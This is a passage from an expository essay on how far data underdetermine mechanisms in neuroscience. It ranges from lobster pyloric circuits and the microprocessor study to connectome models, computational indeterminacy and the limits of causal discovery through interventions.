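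About four million of these, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, based on 15 measures of the rhythm, such as its period and the gaps between bursts, in recordings from 99 lobsters. A network passed if it came within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15, and 452,516 networks did, or 2.2% of the total.

The networks that passed included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to 100 nanosiemens, so each of the six was absent from some working networks. Even when Prinz and colleagues kept only the networks within 10% of one medium-period network on all 15 measures, 633 remained, and most of the synapses still covered the full range of strengths.

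Data on the output rhythm eliminated about 98% of the networks. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of those that passed, and it is weak in real animals too. The period depended largely on the choice of pacemaker. The data could not distinguish among the hundreds of thousands of networks that were left.

These were simplified neurons, and a real circuit has to do more than produce one rhythm. It also has to work in the presence of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave. Prinz and colleagues accepted that this requirement might eliminate more networks. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, critically examined the conclusion Prinz and colleagues had drawn, in light of other experiments and models. It could have turned out that many settings work but all healthy animals use roughly the same one.

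Measurements of real crabs suggest that neurons can keep nearly the same relative timing even when the circuit's underlying properties differ widely. Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, recorded the rhythm in 69 crabs. The period ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but each neuron's burst began and ended at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in every crab. The underlying properties varied much more. In 22 animals, the strength of the synapses from the PD neurons to the LP neuron averaged 57 nanosiemens, with a standard deviation of 23. The LP neuron's response to one neuromodulator also varied widely, as did the activity of six genes for ion channels, the proteins that let current through a neuron's membrane.

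These differences were correlated. Crabs with stronger PD synapses tended to have a larger response to the neuromodulator (0.56), and their LP neurons tended to start firing later in the cycle (0.77). Averaging across animals can therefore mislead. Suppose a circuit works only when the product of two strengths is 1. One animal has strengths of 4 and 0.25, and another has 0.25 and 4. The average of each strength is 2.125, but the product of the averages is about 4.5, so a model built from them would fail. *Multiple models to capture the variability in biological neurons and networks* (Marder and Taylor, 2011) discusses how such variability complicates modelling.

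Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, found that the synaptic properties that most influenced the timing of the crab's LP neuron varied least between animals. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* attributes individual differences in the circuit that controls the leech's heartbeat mainly to the synapses and not to the neurons' own electrical properties. But in simulations, circuit parameters can still vary widely. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), a set of model circuits produced pyloric rhythms with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the range the modellers allowed.

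Whether all these networks count as different mechanisms depends on what we want to explain. In outline, most of the working networks are alike, with a pacemaker inhibiting two other groups of neurons, which fire as the inhibition wears off. If we want to know which synapses matter and how much, the networks are very different, and we can't tell from the rhythm alone which one a given crab has. We could find out by measuring that crab's synapses, so the ambiguity is transient. The differences may also matter in practice, because animals that behave alike when healthy can respond differently to damage, as *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* reports for a neural injury.

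### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Researchers who study the pyloric circuit know what it does and have only a few kinds of neuron to consider. Those who study larger systems depend on statistical methods to infer from recordings what the parts do, and they usually cannot check the answer independently. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried these methods on a system whose design they knew, the MOS 6502. This chip was used in the Apple I computer, and an early Atari games console used an almost identical one. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original Atari games.

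Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated each game as a behaviour, and each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron's spike.

| Method | What it returned | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
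| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 necessary for all three games, 1,565 for none, and the rest for one or two | No transistor is specific to a game; they perform simple operations such as addition |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the last pixel | Strong "tuning" to brightness in a few transistors | The tuned transistors did not directly control brightness |
| Correlating pairs of transistors | Very weak correlations, as if the transistors were independent | Strong coordination across larger groups |
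| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms similar to those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps to predict another (Granger causality) | Some real effects of one region on another | Some other real effects, such as that of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers, which also store data |
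| Summarising all activity in six components | Components that followed the chip's clock and its read-write signal | How the chip processes instructions |

None of the methods led to the explanation a student of electrical engineering would give, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with units such as adders, and stores the result.

The researchers already had a causal model that ran the games, built from the wiring diagram and knowledge of how a transistor works. They lacked a method for getting from that model, or from recordings of it, to a description in terms of adders and registers. The study shows that standard methods can return results much like those from real brains even when the natural interpretation of the results is false. For example, someone who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that the chip had a transistor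 specific to *Donkey Kong*. The study does not show that the data fit several designs equally well, as in the usual kind of underdetermination.

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the methods to do better on brains than on the chip, though they acknowledge that the two differ. Neurons are analogue, slower than transistors and have far more inputs. They also work in parallel on a much larger scale, and they evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the chip. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of part, no randomness and far fewer modules, and investigators can perform any experiment they like on it. The effects of removing a part are also easier to interpret in a chip than in a brain, where other regions may take over.

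Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammalian brain is in many ways more specialised than the chip they studied, so damage to one of its regions might reveal more. Their tests were also narrow, since the chip did nothing but start games, and they say that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Despite these differences, the chip shows that a part can respond strongly to brightness without controlling it. A neuroscientist who finds a neuron with the same kind of response therefore needs some further reason to think that the response reveals the neuron's function.

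### What a wiring diagram leaves open

The chip's wiring was enough to simulate it because the behaviour of a transistor was already known. Nobody knows how every neuron in a brain behaves, and the same wiring can produce different behaviour depending on how the neurons respond to their inputs. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, which fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. An active neuron adds the weight of its connection to the sum, and an inactive one adds 0.

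- With weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, C fires when A and B are both active.
- With weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5, C fires when A or B is active, or both.
- With weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5, C fires when A is active and B is not.

The wiring diagram of the nervous system, or connectome, is the same in all three cases. It shows which neurons connect and at how many synapses, but not how strong each synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits, or how quickly a neuron responds. A connectome of chemical synapses also leaves out other influences on neurons. Some neurons pass current directly to one another through electrical synapses, neuromodulators change how whole circuits behave, and glia, the brain's other main class of cells, also affect activity.

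Knowledge of what the circuit is for can make up for some of this missing information. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the circuits that detect motion in a fruit fly. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, which they took from electron-microscope images of fly brains. They used data on neurotransmitters and receptors to decide which connections excite and which inhibit, and they assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties. That left 734 unknown numbers: a response speed and a resting voltage for each type, and a strength per synapse for each connected pair of types. They set these numbers by training the network to estimate motion in video clips. They used no recordings of neural activity.

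They did this 50 times, which gave 50 models with different values for the unknown numbers, and compared the models with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. The models' median prediction was correct for all 32 types of neuron whose preference experimenters had established. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons are the ones that detect the direction of motion.

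These results required both the wiring and the task. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted neurons' preferences for light or dark well, but not for direction. Models that learned the task but had only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly.

Even together, the wiring and the task left some ambiguity. In a real fly, the T4c neuron responds to upward motion. The 50 models fell into three clusters, in which T4c preferred upward motion (average task error 5.297), preferred downward motion (5.316) or had no preferred direction (5.357). The correct cluster did best, but by such a small margin that performance alone would be weak grounds for choosing it. Recording from T4c would identify the correct cluster. It would also indicate how two other neurons, Mi4 and Mi9, respond to light and dark, because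 their responses are reversed between the upward and downward clusters.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (another version is titled *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*), developed a general theory of how wiring and recordings can be combined to predict neural activity. An artificial "teacher" network stands in for the brain. A "student" network has the same wiring, but its neurons and synapses start with different properties. Even when the student learned to perform the teacher's task, it often did not reproduce the teacher's internal activity. If the student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons could come to match as well. The theory also indicates which neurons would be most informative to record.

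This is encouraging for neuroscientists, since they will probably never record from every neuron in a large brain. But the student and teacher are the same kind of network, so training only has to find the right parameter values. If a real brain depends on a chemical signal that the model omits, there may be no right values to find. Lappalainen and colleagues say that their model cannot account for the effects of neuromodulators or electrical synapses.

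The density of connections matters too. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of their units from the wiring and the task. When the networks had 10% of all possible connections, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85. With 80% it was only 0.38, because many more connection strengths were unknown and so there were more ways to do the task. Adding rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Real nervous systems have sparse connections, so their wiring may reveal more than the general argument suggests.

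How much a wiring diagram reveals also depends on the question. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in a fly larva's brain, the number and weight of the connections govern the gross response, while the exact wiring governs how inputs travel through the network and patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a centre of learning. Sometimes a wiring diagram can suggest a function before anyone has recorded from the cells. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system that these cells help the fly see shapes. Physiologists can now test his predictions of which stimuli the cells respond to.

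### From predicting activity to sharing a mechanism

Researchers build many models of the human brain without a wiring diagram. They train an artificial neural network on a task that people can do, then check whether its internal activity predicts brain activity. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko describes a well-known example from 2014, in which Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained a network to classify objects in images and compared its activity with recordings from monkeys' brains. The network's highest layer predicted about 48.5% of the variation in the responses of individual neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that supports object recognition. This was twice as much as other models predicted, even though the network was not trained on brain data.

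Does this show that the network and the monkey recognise objects in the same way? Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the reasoning that they find in much of the field:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
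3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think that nobody really believes the first premise. If researchers did, they would also have to accept that a model which does *not* do what humans do will not correlate with the data. Yet changes too small for people to notice can make a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, and researchers usually respond by trying to improve the network, not by denying that it correlates with human data. The converse premise, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with the data, is more plausible. But from that premise and a correlation, it doesn't follow that the model does what humans do. Inferring this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like inferring from a wet street that it has rained when someone may have washed the street.

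Scientists can answer that a successful prediction is evidence for a mechanism even if it isn't proof, just as a wet street is some evidence of rain. The strength of that evidence depends on how often models with the wrong mechanism would predict the same activity. Suppose we give a model a 10% chance of sharing the brain's mechanism, and a 90% chance of predicting the activity if it does. If models with other mechanisms would succeed 60% of the time, a successful prediction raises the 10% to only about 14%. If they would succeed 5% of the time, it raises the 10% to about 67%.

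Yamins and his colleague James DiCarlo have given a reason to think the second case is closer to the truth. They suggested that, among networks of the relevant kind, there may be "comparatively few qualitatively distinct, efficiently learnable solutions" to difficult tasks like object recognition. If so, evolution and learning would have pushed the brain towards one of these solutions, and training would push the network the same way. Others have also compared natural selection to the way training gradually adjusts a network to a task.

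In *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, Elber-Dorozko objects that a brain may not have developed an ability by optimising for it. Suppose a scientist who has never seen a light bulb notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator to explain how. Both heat up when connected to electricity, so measurements of the two will correlate. But the radiator is a bad model of the bulb, which heats up because of the way it produces light. Human chess may be similar. People did not evolve to play it, so they presumably use abilities that evolved for other purposes, and a program designed only for chess is unlikely to work the same way. Elber-Dorozko concludes that scientists should expect the method to succeed only when the brain has a subsystem dedicated to the ability.

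This usefully constrains modellers, who should ask how an ability came about before they decide what to train a network to do. It doesn't show that the method fails for object recognition, which is a much more plausible product of evolution than chess. The two histories also don't have to be the same, since Elber-Dorozko accepts that systems with different histories can work in the same way. A defender could add that training on the wrong task should make a model worse at predicting brain activity, so modellers could detect the mistake from the recordings. Elber-Dorozko replies that many different computations will correlate with any set of recordings, as they did on the microprocessor.

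The fly models provide some evidence for each side. The models that performed the task better also had more realistic motion detectors and inputs to those detectors (correlation 0.60), as we would expect if good solutions tend to converge. But the models started with detailed wiring, and training still produced three solutions for T4c. When Lappalainen and colleagues removed the detailed wiring, training on the task did not produce the fly's mechanism.

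### One gate, two functions

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) argue in *The indeterminacy of computation* that even researchers who overcame all these difficulties and knew every physical fact about a circuit might still be unable to say what it computes. Their example is an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) when both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. If a high voltage means 1 and a low voltage means 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If a low voltage means 1 and a high voltage means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR.

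The same reversal turns XOR into a function that gives 1 when its two inputs are equal. Some functions are unchanged by it. A "not" gate swaps high and low, so it computes "not" under either reading, and a circuit that reports the majority of three inputs also computes majority either way. Fresco and colleagues point out that any circuit made entirely of such parts will also be unchanged, but many circuits do change.

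They call this indeterminacy. There may be no fact about which function the gate computes, whereas in underdetermination there is a fact about the mechanism, such as the strength of a crab's synapse, that the evidence doesn't establish.

Some philosophers, including Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak, reply that what the voltages represent determines the function. Physically identical copies of the gate could be installed in two buildings, each with two doors. In the first building, a sensor sends a high voltage when its door is open, so a high output means that both doors are open. In the second, a sensor sends a *low* voltage when its door is open, so a low output means that at least one door is open. We can tell what each gate is doing from the sensors and from how the guards use the output. Fresco and colleagues object that this requires a theory of what makes a physical state represent something,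 which philosophers have not agreed on. A brain has no designer or guard who could tell us what its states represent.

Joe Dewhurst avoids representation by identifying the computation with the voltages themselves. But then an electrical AND gate and one that uses water pressure would not compute the same function, which seems wrong. Fresco and colleagues recommend that researchers also look at the circuit's surroundings, such as neighbouring neurons, for evidence that only one reading explains the animal's behaviour. They cite work on a neuron that helps locusts escape danger as an example of this. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022) go further and argue that scientists can justify choosing between computational descriptions in the same ways as they justify any other hypothesis that the evidence leaves open.

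The indeterminacy is a problem for a psychologist who wants to explain behaviour by what the brain computes, but it is less of a threat to causal models. "AND" and "OR" describe the same device, and both descriptions imply the same voltages and the same effects of changing any of them. They are not rival causal models, unlike the two XOR circuits, so the indeterminacy does not add to the possible mechanisms.

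### Must a model match the brain at all?

Harnad's standard for a model of the mind is T3, which means matching the full range of what people can do in the world. In *The Convergence Argument in Mind-Modelling* (1994), he argues that T4, a complete match to the brain, is too strict a standard. He therefore would not require a model to match data on the brain's structure and activity.

The findings in lobsters and crabs support his complaint about T4. A model that matched every synapse in one crab would not match the next, although both crabs produce the rhythm. Anyone who demands a match to "the brain" must therefore decide which of its features count. Some features clearly count, since almost none of the working networks had a strong synapse from LP to PY. Researchers can discover which features matter by varying them, so T4 need not mean copying everything.

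The fly models count against relying on performance alone, since those trained on the task without detailed wiring poorly predicted what the fly's neurons do. Harnad could answer that detecting motion is only a toy problem, with far more solutions than T3 would have. He may be right, but T3 could still have more than one solution. Separate teams could test this by building T3 robots and comparing their mechanisms. If the robots shared a mechanism, that would be good evidence that T3 is enough to find it. If their mechanisms differed, at most one could be the one people use, and the teams would have to study human brains to learn which, if any, it was.

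## Can experimental interventions single out one causal model?

A neuroscientist who finds a neuron that responds to brightness can't tell from her recordings whether the neuron affects anything else. She might find out by switching it off. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, to see what changes. Interventions can distinguish between many models that fit the same recordings, but only if the experimenter has chosen suitable variables and can change one without disturbing the others.

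### What correlations leave open

A causal graph is a diagram of a causal model, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it affects directly. In the graph X → Y → Z, where the variables might be levels of activity in three brain regions, X affects Z only through Y. To begin with, suppose the arrows never form a loop.

The causal Markov condition links causal graphs to statistics. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can help us predict it any better. In X → Y → Z, X and Z are correlated, but among cases with the same value of Y, knowing X doesn't help us predict Z, so X and Z are independent given Y. Researchers usually also assume faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences except those the Markov condition implies. As Eberhardt (2013) explains in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, the Markov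 condition lets us infer a causal connection from a correlation, and faithfulness lets us infer that there is no connection when there is no correlation.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives a test for this, which Verma and Pearl proved in 1990. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that meet at one variable, as in X → Y ← Z, with no arrow between X and Z.

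Suppose three variables have correlations of 0.8 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and Z, and 0.4 between X and Z. Since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, Y accounts for the whole correlation between X and Z. That rules out X → Y ← Z, in which X and Z would be uncorrelated. But if all the effects are linear and the random variation is normally distributed, three other graphs fit the data equally well: X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z.

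Now suppose an experimenter sets Y to 1. This cuts any arrow into Y, because Y's usual causes no longer control it. The three models predict different averages for X and Z:

| Model | Average X when she sets Y to 1 | Average Z when she sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0 | 0.5 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.8 | 0 |

If she had only waited for Y to reach 1 by itself, X would have averaged 0.8 and Z 0.5 in all three models. Her choice of variable also matters, because setting X would change Y and Z in the first model but neither in the other two, so she could not tell those two apart.

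Observation alone can sometimes single out one causal model. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is X plus independent noise with the same distribution. Y is then −2, 0 or 2. If we reverse the model and explain X by Y, the best linear prediction is X = Y/2, which is exactly right when Y is −2 or 2 but off by 1 when Y is 0. The size of the noise then depends on Y, but a model of this kind requires the noise to be independent of the cause. Eberhardt cites a general 2006 proof by Shohei Shimizu and colleagues that observations identify the whole graph if it has no loops, the effects are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones. We can rely on this result only if we have good reason to believe these assumptions.

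### How many experiments are enough?

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, asked how many experiments it takes to identify the causal graph connecting N variables. In each experiment, the researcher randomises some of the variables and observes the rest, though observing without randomising any also counts as an experiment. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough when N is more than two, and in the worst case all N − 1 are needed. If each can randomise any number of variables, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down to a whole number, are enough.

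The proof considers the variables in pairs. If a researcher randomises A and B responds, A affects B. If B doesn't respond, either B affects A directly or neither directly affects the other. A second test, in which she randomises B or neither variable, will show which.

An experimenter can test every pair of eight variables twice in four experiments by numbering the variables from 000 to 111 in binary. In the first experiment she randomises the four whose first digit is 1, in the second the four whose second digit is 1, and in the third the four whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment that randomises one variable and not the other. In the fourth experiment she only observes, which tests every pair again with neither variable randomised. Randomising one variable at a time could have taken seven experiments. For 1,000 variables,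 the numbers are 10 and 999.

These numbers are surprisingly small, but the theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The researcher already has the right variables.
- No unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones.
- There are no feedback loops.
- Each intervention completely controls its targets, and affects other variables only through them.
- Faithfulness holds, and there are enough data to reveal every independence.
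- The same graph applies to every individual, and the way the researcher selected them has not distorted the correlations.

The brain is full of feedback loops, but *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) notes that many popular methods in neuroscience assume there are none. A modeller can often remove a loop by treating a region's activity at successive moments as separate variables, but the measurements must then be faster than the feedback.

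An intervention may also affect individuals differently. If an instruction makes half the participants faster and the other half slower by the same amount, a randomised experiment finds no average effect, although the instruction affects everyone. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that psychologists can realistically hold other causes constant only across groups, and that findings about groups don't justify conclusions about individuals. Repeated experiments on one person can help when the effects wear off quickly, as they might for a brief flash of light but not for a lesson.

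### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel. Suppose raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.8, and raising Y by one unit raises Z by 0.5. Raising X by one unit also directly lowers Z by 0.4. The indirect effect of X on Z is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the total effect is zero. X and Z are uncorrelated even though X affects Z by two routes.

The remaining correlations are 0.8 between X and Y and 0.5 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18 between Y and Z. A researcher who assumed faithfulness, and no loops or hidden causes, would infer the graph X → Y ← Z. This graph omits the direct effect of X on Z and reverses the arrow between Y and Z. Randomising X would not reveal the mistake, because Z would stay the same. Randomising Y would, because Z would change by 0.5 for each unit of Y. To find the direct effect of −0.4, she would have to change X while holding Y constant.

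Peter Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that exact cancellation has a probability of zero if the strengths of the effects behave like random draws from a continuous range. But *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* argues that evolution does not draw them at random. Some sea slugs, for example, live in estuaries, where salinity changes greatly with the tides and seasons. The outside water affects their muscle cells in several ways, but two ion pumps work together to keep the cells' overall ion concentration steady. Over the range of conditions in which the slugs live, the salinity inside the cells does not vary with the salinity outside. Slugs whose mechanisms were badly balanced would have been less likely to survive.

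Near-cancellation causes the same problem. If the indirect effect were 0.41 instead of 0.4, the correlation between X and Z would be 0.01, which would take tens of thousands of observations to detect reliably. Timing can also hide an effect. If a system corrects a disturbance within 50 milliseconds, an instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds may miss it.

Brains also regulate themselves, so neuroscientists should hesitate to infer from a missing correlation that two variables are unconnected. The same caution applies when disabling part of a brain has no effect, since a backup may have taken over. The slug example doesn't show how often cancellation misleads researchers in practice.

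### Hidden causes

Randomising a variable frees it from all its usual causes, including those nobody has thought of. If an unmeasured variable makes X and Z rise and fall together, randomising X will break that correlation. This is the main reason to regard randomised experiments as the gold standard for discovering causes.

Eberhardt shows that if there are hidden causes, experiments that randomise one variable at a time may still not single out one causal model. Suppose X affects Y and Y affects Z, and we want to know whether X also affects Z directly. A hidden variable U affects both X and Z, and another, V, affects both Y and Z. If we randomise X, Z may change even without a direct effect, because X affects it through Y. Comparing only cases with the same value of Y doesn't help. If Y is high although X is low, V is probably making it high, so this comparison creates a correlation between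 X and V, and therefore between X and Z. If we randomise Y instead, U still makes X and Z correlated. Randomising Z removes the influence of all its other causes, including any direct effect of X. To see whether there is a direct effect, we have to control X and Y in the same experiment.

Assuming that effects are linear would solve the problem. Suppose that setting X changes Y by 0.8 per unit and setting Y changes Z by 0.5 per unit. If setting X changes Z by 0.4 per unit, the route through Y accounts for the whole effect (0.8 × 0.5). If it changes Z by 0.6, X also has a direct effect of 0.2 on Z. Eberhardt and two colleagues had already proved that single-variable experiments can identify the graph of a linear system, even with hidden causes and feedback loops. Without linearity or a similar assumption, identifying the graph of N variables may take N experiments, including one that controls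 all but one of the variables at once, which for 1,000 neurons would mean controlling 999.

He also constructs two models that no experiment on X, Y and Z can tell apart. Every variable is either on or off. In one model, X has no direct effect on Z, which comes on with a probability of 0.8 whenever an experimenter turns Y on. In the other, if the experimenter turns on both X and Y, the probability is 0.825, 0.775, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the states of the hidden variables U and V. These four cases are equally likely, so the average probability is 0.8 and X seems to make no difference. An experimenter could detect its effect only by also controlling or measuring U and V.

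This example shows that a model can have a rival that no experiment on a given set of variables can rule out, as step 4 of the argument for underdetermination requires. But this is only because the four probabilities balance exactly, and only while U and V stay hidden. Eberhardt also describes less extreme pairs of models, which experiments can tell apart only by controlling two variables at once, and says it is unclear how common even these are. His general conclusion, that experiments identify causes only in combination with assumptions about the system, seems right and does not depend on how common such pairs are.

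### Interventions that miss their target

Psychologists usually randomise what people see, hear or are told, rather than what happens inside them. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, illustrate the limits of this with an imaginary experiment in which people drink ordinary or alcohol-free beer before a reaction-time test. Randomising the beer can show that alcohol slows reactions and reduces activity in two brain regions. Suppose activity in those regions remains correlated whichever other measured variables we account for. The first region may affect the second, the second may affect the first, or a hidden variable may affect both. All these models predict the same effects of alcohol, so we have to intervene on the regions themselves to distinguish between them.

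Intervening precisely on one variable is difficult. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil outside the head creates a field inside the brain. The field acts broadly, people respond to it differently, and researchers don't fully understand its effects. Suppose the true model is X → Y → Z, but the stimulation that sets Y to 1 also spreads to X and raises it by 0.8. X will average 0.8 and Z 0.5, the same averages expected under X ← Y → Z. The experimenter will wrongly conclude that Y affects X, because the stimulation raised X directly.

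Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once. Eronen argues that psychological interventions are likely to be fat-handed and "soft", meaning they influence a variable without overriding its usual causes. For example, telling people they did badly on a test may lower their confidence, but it may also upset or distract them, and some will remain confident anyway.

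Electrodes inside the brain are more precise. In a study that Weichwald and Peters describe, Dubois and colleagues first inferred causal connections from brain scans of a large group of people, without intervening. They then stimulated specific brain regions in a smaller group of neurosurgical patients with epilepsy while scanning them, and used the results to revise the inferred connections. Scans alone are often not enough to determine the direction of an arrow, but if stimulating one region changes another, the first must have a causal route to the second, unless the current has spread to the second region. It may still be unclear what the stimulation does to the variable in the model, since the scanner measures blood oxygen and not the firing of neurons.

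In animals, neuroscientists can use optogenetics to make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then control them with light. But this may not give complete control either. Suppose neurons A and B both receive input from C, which makes them tend to fire together. If the light completely determined when A fired, C could no longer affect A's timing, and the correlation would disappear. *A causal inference approach of monosynapses from spike trains* (2024) reports that quite strong correlations of this kind persist during optogenetic stimulation. The light can make a neuron fire more often while its exact timing still depends on its usual inputs.

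The effects an experiment detects depend on the analysis as well as the equipment. *Nonparametric Causal Inference for Optogenetics* (2024) presents a method for estimating the effects of sequences of light stimulation. Applied to data from a recent experiment, the method reveals effects on behaviour that standard analyses obscure. For instance, comparing only average behaviour with and without the light could miss an effect that reverses when the animal receives the light on several trials in a row.

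When researchers can't intervene precisely, Weichwald and Peters suggest looking for models that work across different people, days or tasks. Suppose we want to predict Y, the activity in a brain region, from one of its causes and one of its effects. The effect may predict Y very well in one person but poorly in another if something else also influences the effect. The relationship between Y and its causes should stay the same, as long as the differences between people don't act directly on Y. A model that fails this test is incomplete or has the wrong variables, but some non-causal models also pass.

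### Choosing the variables

All these methods start from a list of variables, and a researcher can choose the wrong ones before the first experiment. Scientists once disagreed about whether a diet high in cholesterol was good or bad for the heart, partly because total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds with opposite effects on heart disease. The effect of raising the total depends on which kind we raise. Weichwald and Peters point out that brain activity could raise the same problem. Suppose one group of neurons, L, delays a response by 10 milliseconds per unit of activity, and another, H, speeds it up by the same amount. An experimenter sets their total activity to 10 units. If L has 7 and H has 3, the response is 40 milliseconds slower, but if L has 3 and H has 7, it is 40 milliseconds faster, so setting the total to 10 has no single effect. This problem is hard to avoid in brain scans,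 where a single point reflects the activity of thousands of neurons.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) shows that averaging variables can make the direction of causation ambiguous. Suppose X₁ affects Y₁, and separately Y₂ affects X₂. A researcher studies only the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. If she can manipulate only X₁ and Y₁, she will find that the X average affects the Y average but not the reverse. If she can manipulate only X₂ and Y₂, she will find the opposite. Both results are correct, because the causal direction between the averages depends on which variables she can manipulate. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that there may be no adequate causal graph for total cholesterol and heart disease. If so, a method could still identify a graph under its own assumptions, but the graph's predictions about interventions would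 be wrong.

*Green and grue causal variables* discusses a deeper worry, that two different sets of variables can describe the same system equally well. Suppose alertness (A) affects accuracy (B), so that B = 0.5A plus noise. We could replace B with R = B − 0.5A, which is how much more accurate a person is than their alertness predicts. The first description has an arrow from A to B, while the second has no arrow between A and R. But we can translate every statement about A and B into one about A and R, including statements about the effects of interventions. So the two descriptions are not rival mechanisms, just as "AND" and "OR" were not for the electronic gate.

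Total activity is different from the separate activities of L and H, because the result depends on how we set the total. This suggests testing a variable by setting it to the same value in several ways. If the effects differ, the variable is too coarse. Woodward, in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, accepts that researchers who use different variables will often reach different causal conclusions, but holds that some choices are better than others. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. Researchers can therefore use experiments to find faults in their choice of variables, but a variable that passes with every method they have tried may fail with another.

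### Back to the two circuits

An engineer who can't read the inner wires of the XOR box, but can force one of them to 0, can still find out which circuit it contains. As before, Circuit 1 is (A or B) and not (A and B), Circuit 2 is (A and not B) or (B and not A), and the two inner wires carry the results of the two brackets in order. With one wire forced to 0, the outputs are:

| A | B | Circuit 1, first wire at 0 | Circuit 1, second wire at 0 | Circuit 2, first wire at 0 | Circuit 2, second wire at 0 |
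|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four columns of outputs are different, so she doesn't need to know which inner wire is the first. But she does need to know that the wire she is forcing is an inner one. If she forces the output wire to 0 by mistake, the output will always be 0, and she will conclude that the box contains Circuit 1 whichever circuit is inside. She will also mistake Circuit 2 for Circuit 1 if forcing its first wire to 0 also forces the second to 0.

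Researchers don't know in advance which parts of a brain correspond to the variables in a causal model, and a single variable may correspond to the joint activity of many cells. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that even in a small artificial network trained to compute XOR, interventions confirmed two different algorithms, each in more than one place in the network.

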